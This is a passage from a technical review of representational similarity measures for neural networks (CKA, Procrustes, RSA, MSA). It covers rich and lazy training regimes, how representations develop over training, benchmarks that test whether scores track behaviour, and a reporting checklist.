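| Lazy | Irregular, with a different pattern for each seed | Much the same irregular pattern |

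MSA similarities between trained and untrained networks agreed with these maps. Training moved the rich networks far from their starting geometry, while a trained lazy network stayed close to the untrained network from the same seed. A lazy network can learn the task with little change in its hidden geometry, so a flat curve of similarity to the initial network doesn't show that training failed.

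Procrustes and MSA gave very different scores when used to compare the trained rich and lazy networks. Procrustes similarity was almost perfect, and plots of each layer's main directions of activity also looked alike in the two regimes. MSA similarity was low relative to the variation between seeds within a regime. A map of the spectral ratio showed that most of the difference MSA measured lay near the class boundaries.

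Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino then varied the regime (rich or lazy), the number of classes (two or five) and the seed. MSA similarity fell in fairly even steps as networks differed in more of these settings. RSA, CKA and the other measures showed only small differences between rich and lazy networks, and some gave high scores even to networks that shared the fewest settings.

However, Procrustes, RSA and kernel CKA ranked the comparisons exactly as MSA did (Spearman correlation of 1), so MSA's advantage over these three measures was only in the size of the gaps between scores. The correlation with MSA's ranking was 0.8 for linear regression and 0.74 for CCA.

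Larger gaps are easier to see on a plot, but a change of scale can also produce them. For example, CKA values of 0.999 and 0.99 look almost equal, while the corresponding angles are 2.6 and 8.1 degrees. A better test of whether MSA separates the regimes more reliably would be to compute d′ for every measure, dividing the gap between groups by the spread within them.

### How one task direction reshapes the metric

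Brandon and colleagues calculated how the metric develops in a linear network, y = W₂W₁x, that learns their two-angle AND task, where x lists the cosine and sine of each angle in turn and an angle is "on" between 0 and 180 degrees. A linear network can't solve this task exactly, but its learning follows a simple formula:

1. Averaged over all angles, the target correlates only with the two sines, and equally with both. The vector of correlations is (0, 1/2π, 0, 1/2π), which has length s = 1/(π√2) ≈ 0.225.
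2. Training therefore strengthens a single direction, v = (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2, which responds to sin θ₁ + sin θ₂. The weights on the cosines don't change.
3. Let u = W₂W₁v be the strength with which the whole network passes on this direction. If both layers start with small weights of matching size along it, gradient descent gives

τ du/dt = u(S − u),

where S = 2s ≈ 0.45 and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The solution is

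u(t) = S e^(St/τ) / (e^(St/τ) − 1 + S/u₀),

with u₀ the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient depends on the weights of the other, and both are small. It slows again as u approaches S. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, u reaches half its final value at t = 13.6τ. Starting ten times lower delays this by about 5τ.

To obtain the metric, we split the hidden weights into W₁ = avᵀ + W⊥. The vector a contains the hidden units' weights on the task direction, and W⊥ contains everything perpendicular to that direction. Only a grows. The metric is then approximately

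G = ½|a|² [[cos²θ₁, cos θ₁ cos θ₂], [cos θ₁ cos θ₂, cos²θ₂]] + G⊥,

where G⊥ comes from the unchanging weights W⊥. With matching layers, |a|² equals u, so the task part of the metric follows the same S-shaped curve.

In a wide layer, the metric starts as a multiple of the identity at every input. As u grows, the metric becomes largest where the cosines are largest, at the boundaries of the two angles. The task part of the metric has determinant zero because the network learns only one combination of the angles. If the initial weights are small, G⊥ is small too, and the trained metric is nearly degenerate.

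This affects how MSA changes during training. If the initial metric at the input with both angles at 0 is 0.001 times the identity, then u₀ is also 0.001. The stretching then grows in one direction and stays the same in the other, and the spectral ratio distance from the start is 1 − √(0.001/u). This distance reaches 0.5 when u is 0.004, less than 1% of u's final value. This happens at 3.1τ, long before the output has improved much. The distance is 0.95 by the end of training, so more than half of the change in MSA at this input comes before most of the learning.

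Brandon and colleagues found that the formula predicted u very well in a trained linear network. It was also a reasonable approximation early in the training of a tanh network, before the nonlinearity became important.

### Testing inputs left out of training

Brandon and colleagues also trained tanh networks with 100 hidden units on XOR. They left part of the torus of inputs out of training and then tested the networks on that part. The rich networks generalised to the missing region, but the lazy ones did not.

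The hidden weights suggest why. The rich networks did not use the cosines, like the four-unit network described earlier. Such a network responds identically to angles with the same sine, such as 60 and 120 degrees, so training on one also determines its output for the other. The lazy networks kept random, nearly perpendicular projections of all four inputs, so they did not necessarily respond alike to the two angles.

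Under this explanation, the result depends on the task and the training set. Ignoring the cosine helps only because the boundaries lie at 0 and 180 degrees and the correct answer is the same on both sides of a class centre. If the rule changed inside the missing region, a rich network would extend the wrong pattern into it. The network also generalises only if the training set contains the mirror images of the missing angles.

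Other measurements were consistent with this. Across ten seeds, the rich networks developed representations with a lower participation ratio. Their curvature peaked at the class centres, while the lazy networks were mostly flat with small random peaks. Rich networks also learned slightly more slowly at first, and they again generalised better on AND.

Networks in the two regimes did equally well when Brandon and colleagues added noise to the angles. When they instead placed the inputs in a higher-dimensional space and added noise in all directions, the rich networks were more robust, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Most of that noise lies in directions that don't affect the answer, and rich networks suppress these directions.

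### Do early layers settle first?

When Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA in 2017, they reported that layers near the input reach their final representations before later ones. They suggested saving computation by freezing the early layers partway through training. SVCCA did poorly in later tests of matching layers across networks, so evidence from another measure is useful.

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) ran such a test in *Tending Towards Stability*, using linear CKA to compare checkpoints of five Pythia language models with each model's last checkpoint. They examined the two kinds of update that each block adds to the residual stream, those from attention, which gathers information from other tokens, and those from a small feedforward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Earlier layers approached their final state sooner in all five models, which range from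 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Larger models also settled sooner. After 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's average CKA with its last checkpoint was about 0.8 for the MLP updates and 0.7 for attention. In the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, it was around 0.5. Most of the difference came from later layers, which settled early in the large models but only towards the end of training in the small ones. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used ordinary CKA, which gives wide layers higher scores when there are few inputs, so the comparison across sizes is reliable only with enough tokens.

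Diehl Martinez and colleagues also measured the *effective rank* of each layer's output weights, which is the number of directions the weights use substantially. Attention layers with a high effective rank were more likely to settle early. For MLP layers, this relation was strong only in the smallest model. They stress that these are correlations, so raising the rank might not make a layer settle sooner.

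Later layers may settle after earlier ones partly because a later layer's input comes from the earlier layers, so its activity can change even when its own weights stay fixed. To separate the effect of changing input from that of changing weights, we could take the later layer from each checkpoint and feed it the activity that the layers below it produce at the end of training. Any remaining change in its activity would come from its own weights.

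### Different networks on similar paths

Mao and colleagues followed the outputs of image classifiers during training. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation, data augmentation and seed. With about 70 checkpoints per run, this gave 151,407 models.

They described each model by the class probabilities it assigned to all 50,000 training images. For one image, the distance between two models with probabilities p(c) and q(c) is the Bhattacharyya distance,

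−ln Σ √(p(c) q(c)),

where the sum is over classes. They averaged this distance over images. If one model gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each and another is certain of the first, the distance is −ln √0.5 = 0.35.

Mao and colleagues measured a model's *progress* along the shortest path from "ignorance", which gives every class the same probability, to "truth", which gives the correct class a probability of 1. Progress is the position, from 0 to 1, of the point on this path nearest to the model. To compare two runs, they averaged the distance between them at equal progress, which removes differences in training speed.

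The runs followed similar paths, and three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet the figure was 84%. The similarity was not limited to the beginning and end of training, and all the paths lay far from the shortest one. Other findings were:

- Architecture distinguished the paths most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Regularisation had little effect.
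- A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but advanced further with each update.
- Networks that first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when they were retrained on the true ones.
- On test images, three dimensions accounted for 63%, and architectures differed more clearly.

Thousands of different runs share a few dimensions. This is more informative than finding a low-dimensional path for a single run, which would not be surprising. If we used squared Euclidean distances, even a random walk in a space with very many dimensions would score about 92% on the same measure with three dimensions.

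The study concerns outputs, and Braun and colleagues' examples show that networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden layers. Successful classifiers' outputs also have to end close to the correct labels for their training images, which limits how much the networks' outputs can differ late in training. The results therefore don't establish that hidden representations develop along a common path.

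### Changes that the loss does not show

A language model's loss usually falls steadily during training, but measures of its representational geometry can rise at some stages and fall at others. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured the last layer's response to the final token of text sequences, using checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. One of its measures, RankMe, is an effective rank computed from activations instead of weights. In the earlier example with ten directions, RankMe falls from 10 to 5.7 as the task direction grows. The other measure is how quickly variance declines from the strongest direction to the weakest.

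Both families passed through the same three phases across model sizes, including models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The first was a warm-up phase. Activity then spread over more directions in an "entropy-seeking" phase and concentrated in fewer in a "compression-seeking" phase. Effective rank is a useful addition to the three similarity curves because they could show that the representation was changing in these phases, but not whether it was expanding or contracting.

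Accuracy and representations can also change at different times. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model shifted between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The activations of an OLMo model of the same size kept changing after its accuracy had mostly levelled off.

Some researchers instead train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations, at each checkpoint. They treat a rise in its accuracy as the moment the model acquires the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) objects that nobody has independently confirmed this link, and recommends tracking the geometry directly. A probe trained afresh at each checkpoint can adapt to any rotation of the activations, so its accuracy may stay level while the representation changes. A change in geometry, in turn,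 may not affect what the model does. Probes and geometric measures are therefore more informative together, especially if we also test an old probe on new checkpoints to see when its directions stop predicting the concept.

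## Checking whether a similarity score reflects what networks do

Debiasing, baselines and repeated seeds make a similarity score accurate. An accurate score may still be unrelated to anything we want to know about the networks, such as whether they make the same mistakes. Braun and colleagues constructed networks that share a representation and behave differently, and others that do the reverse, so we have to test whether a score reflects behaviour in networks that were trained normally. There are three kinds of test:

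- **Known ground truth:** choose networks whose differences we already know, and see whether the measure recovers them.
- **Agreement with behaviour:** see whether networks with more similar representations also perform more alike.
- **Intervention:** change a network's activity, and see whether its outputs change as the geometry predicts.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, evaluated similarity measures as one would a diagnostic test. A measure should be *sensitive*, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and *specific*, remaining stable under changes that don't. They tested PWCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance this way, mainly on the language model BERT.

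The specificity test assumes that two networks differing only in their random seed are essentially alike. Layer 7 of one BERT model should then be closer to layer 7 of another than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA failed this test because, on average over five pairs of models, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of the same model. Under CKA, layers 4 and 10 of the same model were further from layer 7 than the other model's layer 7 was. Under Procrustes, this was true only of layers four or five away.

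To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest. They counted a change as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between two models trained from different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a linear probe judged the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy began at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

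| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because directions with little variance hardly count in it. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, comparing a layer with its truncated copy gives

CKA = √(Σ_kept λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²) and Procrustes cosine = √(Σ_kept λᵢ / Σ λᵢ).

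If the variances of a representation's 768 principal components fall off as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, keeping only the strongest 23 components (3%) gives a representation whose CKA with the original is 0.987 but whose Procrustes cosine with it is 0.719.

Ding and colleagues then tested agreement with behaviour directly. In each collection of representations, they took the best-performing one as a reference and correlated every other representation's distance from it with the difference in performance. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations.

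| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
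| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

The third row weakens the assumption behind the specificity test. The sentences in each misleading pair share their words, but one doesn't follow from the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60% across fine-tuning seeds, so some differences between seeds matter for behaviour. All three measures, computed from activity on ordinary sentences, partly predicted this accuracy.

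In the last three rows, no measure predicted performance well. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy varied less in these collections, or because two sources of random variation are harder to account for together. Either way, similarity on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that two networks will perform equally well on unfamiliar ones.

### A benchmark with 24 measures

*ReSi* extends this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use predictions, correlating the similarity of two networks with the difference in their accuracy or in the probabilities they assign to each class.

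The other four tests use known differences. In three of them, the researchers trained groups of five networks and varied the share of random labels in the data, how reliably artificial features gave away the answer, or the amount of augmentation (altered copies of the training inputs). Networks from the same group should score as more similar than networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

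The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Jaccard similarity is the number of an input's nearest neighbours that two networks share, divided by the number that appear in either network's list of neighbours.

| Test | CKA: BERT | CKA: ResNet18 | Procrustes: BERT | Procrustes: ResNet18 | Jaccard: BERT | Jaccard: ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
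| Class probabilities | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Give-away features | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last row show correlations. The others show areas under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means the scores separate same-group pairs from the rest perfectly. An uninformative score would give an area about equal to the fraction of pairs that are in the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five and lower when there are more groups.

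No similarity measure was best for language, vision and graphs alike. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, did best for vision. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

Preprocessing also made a large difference. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale each matrix to size one. On BERT with random labels, rescaling lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.49, probably because the size of the activations carried information about the training labels.

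The benchmark mostly compares the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for earlier layers. Its checks of the networks' accuracy also don't guarantee that networks trained in the same way learned the same thing.

For brain recordings, anatomy can provide the ground truth, because responses from the same cortical area in two people should be more alike than responses from different areas. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* finds that a combination of several measures groups responses by area more clearly than any single measure.

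### Which measures agree with behaviour

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well similarity measures agree with behaviour, using 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four architectures, and 20 image datasets. Some datasets kept ImageNet's classes but altered the images, for example into silhouettes, and others set new tasks such as recognising flowers. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a linear readout, usually on the layer before the output. They compared the readouts' class probabilities, their confusions between classes and which images each readout got right.

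The average correlation between models' representational similarity and their behavioural similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA. Bo and colleagues note that linear regression can give high scores even between trained and untrained networks, because a flexible mapping can turn a complex representation into a simpler one.

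The untrained networks probably account for part of this ranking. Every behavioural comparison separated trained from untrained models well, with an average d′ of at least 1.68, but none separated architectures with a d′ above 0.61. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA. A measure could therefore agree with behaviour mainly because it separates trained from untrained networks. Repeating the analysis with only trained models would show how much agreement remains. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they compared mostly coarse differences between models.

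### Moving the score without changing the function

CKA can change a lot without any change in what a network does. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and coworkers took two identical representations and moved the response to a single input in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as separable. They also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA values they had chosen in advance, and this barely affected the network's function. Murphy and colleagues add that shifting a subset of the inputs has a similar effect.

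A small calculation shows how this works. Take 1,000 centred responses of length 1 that spread evenly over ten directions, and let the readout ignore an eleventh direction. Moving responses along the eleventh direction can't change any output. If we move some of them by a distance t, the table of similarities K becomes

K + t²ccᵀ,

where c is a list with 1 for each moved input and 0 for the others, minus its mean. The added term grows with the square of the distance and soon dominates the table.

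| Responses moved | Distance | CKA with the original | Procrustes cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| One | 100 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| A random half | 1 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| A random half | 3 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The shift also affects Procrustes, though less strongly. A plot of response lengths would reveal a single extreme outlier. A shift of half the inputs is harder to notice, but recomputing the score without the strongest principal component would reveal it.

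It is just as easy to construct the opposite failure, in which the similarity score stays high but the network stops working. If ten directions each have a variance of 100 and the readout uses only an eleventh with a variance of 1, deleting the eleventh destroys the network's answers but leaves CKA above 0.9999. These constructed examples don't show how often training produces such cases, but Ding and colleagues' deletion test does show that CKA can be insensitive to the loss of components that matter for a real task.

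### What a linear readout could recover

The link between CKA and linear readouts, mentioned earlier, follows from a short calculation. Suppose we train a linear readout on network A's layer to predict a list of targets y, one per input, with a penalty μ on the squared size of its weights. With K = AAᵀ, its predictions are

K(K + μI)⁻¹y,

which is close to Ky/μ when the penalty is heavy. For network B, with L = BBᵀ, the predictions are close to Ly/μ. If we average the overlap between the two sets of predictions over random targets and divide by their typical sizes, we get

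tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) · tr(L²)),

which is linear CKA for centred data. With no penalty, the same average depends on the squared canonical correlations instead.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that the Procrustes distance places an upper limit on the distance between the best linear readouts. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees similar readouts. A large one implies different readouts only if the representations have a low participation ratio.

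This gives CKA and Procrustes a functional meaning, with three restrictions:

- The average covers many possible tasks, and the one the network performs may be an exception, as when its readout relies on a direction with little variance.
- It concerns the best possible readout, which may differ from the one the network has.
- It concerns linear readouts. Almudévar and Ortega similarly argue that a measure's invariances determine which family of readouts it describes.

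The link helps explain Bo and colleagues' results, because they measured behaviour with linear readouts trained on the layers they compared. But CCA also has a decoding interpretation, and it agreed with behaviour least, so the tasks and penalties implicit in a measure evidently matter.

### Same readout, different units

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) object in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that a readout can recover the same information from two networks whose units divide the computation differently. RSA, CKA and Procrustes treat each input as a point, whereas Bertram and colleagues treat each unit as a point, located by its responses to the inputs. They call the resulting cloud the *encoding manifold*. It forms clusters if units specialise in different inputs and a continuum if their preferences vary gradually.

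They compare two such clouds using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Computing it involves searching for a soft matching of units under which pairs that are close together in one cloud are also close in the other.

The main experiment used 40 three-layer convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. Twenty were trained normally, and the other 20 were trained with an additional objective that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate.

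| Comparison with normally trained networks | Normal training | Training for specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The three standard scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but the similarity of the units fell by almost half. The specialised networks also relied more on separate pathways for each digit. Making the additional objective five times stronger did start to lower the standard scores, including RSA to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936.

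The evidence that the two groups behave differently is weaker. Average accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 31.8% for normal networks and 28.2% for specialised ones, a significant difference. But the groups did not differ significantly at any single level of blur.

Bertram and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. They selected about 100 neurons, either spread across the encoding manifold or bunched in a few places, and compared each selection with the full population. Most scores were close to their maximum for both selections. The exception was the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in one visual area when the neurons were bunched. The standard scores gave similar results for a vision transformer. These tests compare a sample with the population it came from, which is easier to match than a separate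 network.

CKA and Procrustes miss this change because they ignore rotations, and a rotation can mix the responses of specialised units. Measures that pair single units, such as soft matching, could detect it, but Bertram and colleagues did not test them, so it is unclear what the Gromov–Wasserstein distance adds. Bertram and colleagues accept that earlier work had already shown that the standard measures concern readouts. They also note that their training objective changes how sharply units respond and how they connect, as well as how they cluster. Nobody, they add, has yet tested their distance against known differences in circuits.

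The criticism applies to inferring from a high CKA that two networks use the same circuits, but not to claims about what a linear readout can recover. The result may also be less relevant to networks with few spare units, since the theorems in *Contravariance Theory* imply that hard tasks leave such networks less freedom to rearrange their units.

### Intervening on the activity

Correlations between similarity and behaviour don't show that a network uses the geometry we measured. One way to test whether it does is *model stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. If the combined network works, the first network's representation contains the information that the second network's later layers use. A powerful connection can overstate the match by learning some of the computation itself.

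*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA on two image datasets and repeats both on generated images that produce almost the same response in the front network as the originals. On the generated images, CKA can differ markedly from the stitching result.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, intervened within a single network to test whether the shape of a representation affects its outputs. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Their procedure had four steps:

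1. Average the activity in layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per answer.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these points. For weekdays it is a closed loop, with neighbouring days next to each other.
3. Fit a second curve to the model's output probabilities in the same way.
4. Replace the layer's activity with 50 points along a path between two answers, and record the outputs.

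The experiment compared paths along the fitted curve with straight lines through state space. The correlations in the table relate distances between answers in the layer to distances along the output curve. The deviations measure how far the outputs were from the output curve during the intervention.

| Task | Correlation: along the curve | Correlation: straight line | Deviation: along the curve | Deviation: straight line |
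|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through the intermediate days in order, whereas moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

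Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activity that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve in the layer better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. In another task, the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row with little effect on the column, and moving along the other did the reverse.

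These interventions are good evidence that, in such tasks, distances along a representation's surface predict changes in output better than straight-line distances do. This supports measures of intrinsic geometry, such as MSA. However, the result partly follows from how the curve is defined, because it passes through the average activity for each answer, and we would expect activity near each average to produce the corresponding answer. Layer 28 is also close to the 32-layer model's output.

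The study did not compare networks or test any similarity score. To test a score, we could take pairs of networks whose scores vary and move both networks in each pair along corresponding paths. A useful score would be higher for pairs whose outputs change in the same way.

### A reporting checklist

A published comparison should state the following:

1. **Measure.** Give the formula, the preprocessing and the invariances, and explain why these invariances suit the question. For Procrustes, include whether the matrices were rescaled.
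2. **Inputs.** Describe the inputs and how they vary, the layers compared and how those layers were chosen. For MSA, also give the input coordinates.
3. **Sample size.** Give the number of inputs and units, and show that the score stays steady as inputs are added. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, but kernel CKA with a narrow bandwidth still varied slightly more with 30,000.
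4. **Baselines.** Report scores for shuffled inputs where the measure allows it, for untrained networks, and for pairs that differ only in their seed.
5. **Seeds.** Give the number of networks trained, and estimate uncertainty from networks instead of treating pairs as independent.
6. **Functional check.** Match the check to the claim. For similar behaviour, report how often the networks' predictions agree, including on unfamiliar inputs. For similar information, test readouts on new inputs. For a shared mechanism, intervene on the activity or compare single units.

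A short report, with invented numbers, could read: "Debiased linear CKA between the last hidden layers of five ResNets and five transformers averaged 0.55 on 10,000 test images. It averaged 0.80 between networks of the same architecture, 0.20 between untrained networks, and 0 when the images were shuffled. Networks of different architectures disagreed on 12% of labels, and networks of the same architecture disagreed on 8%."
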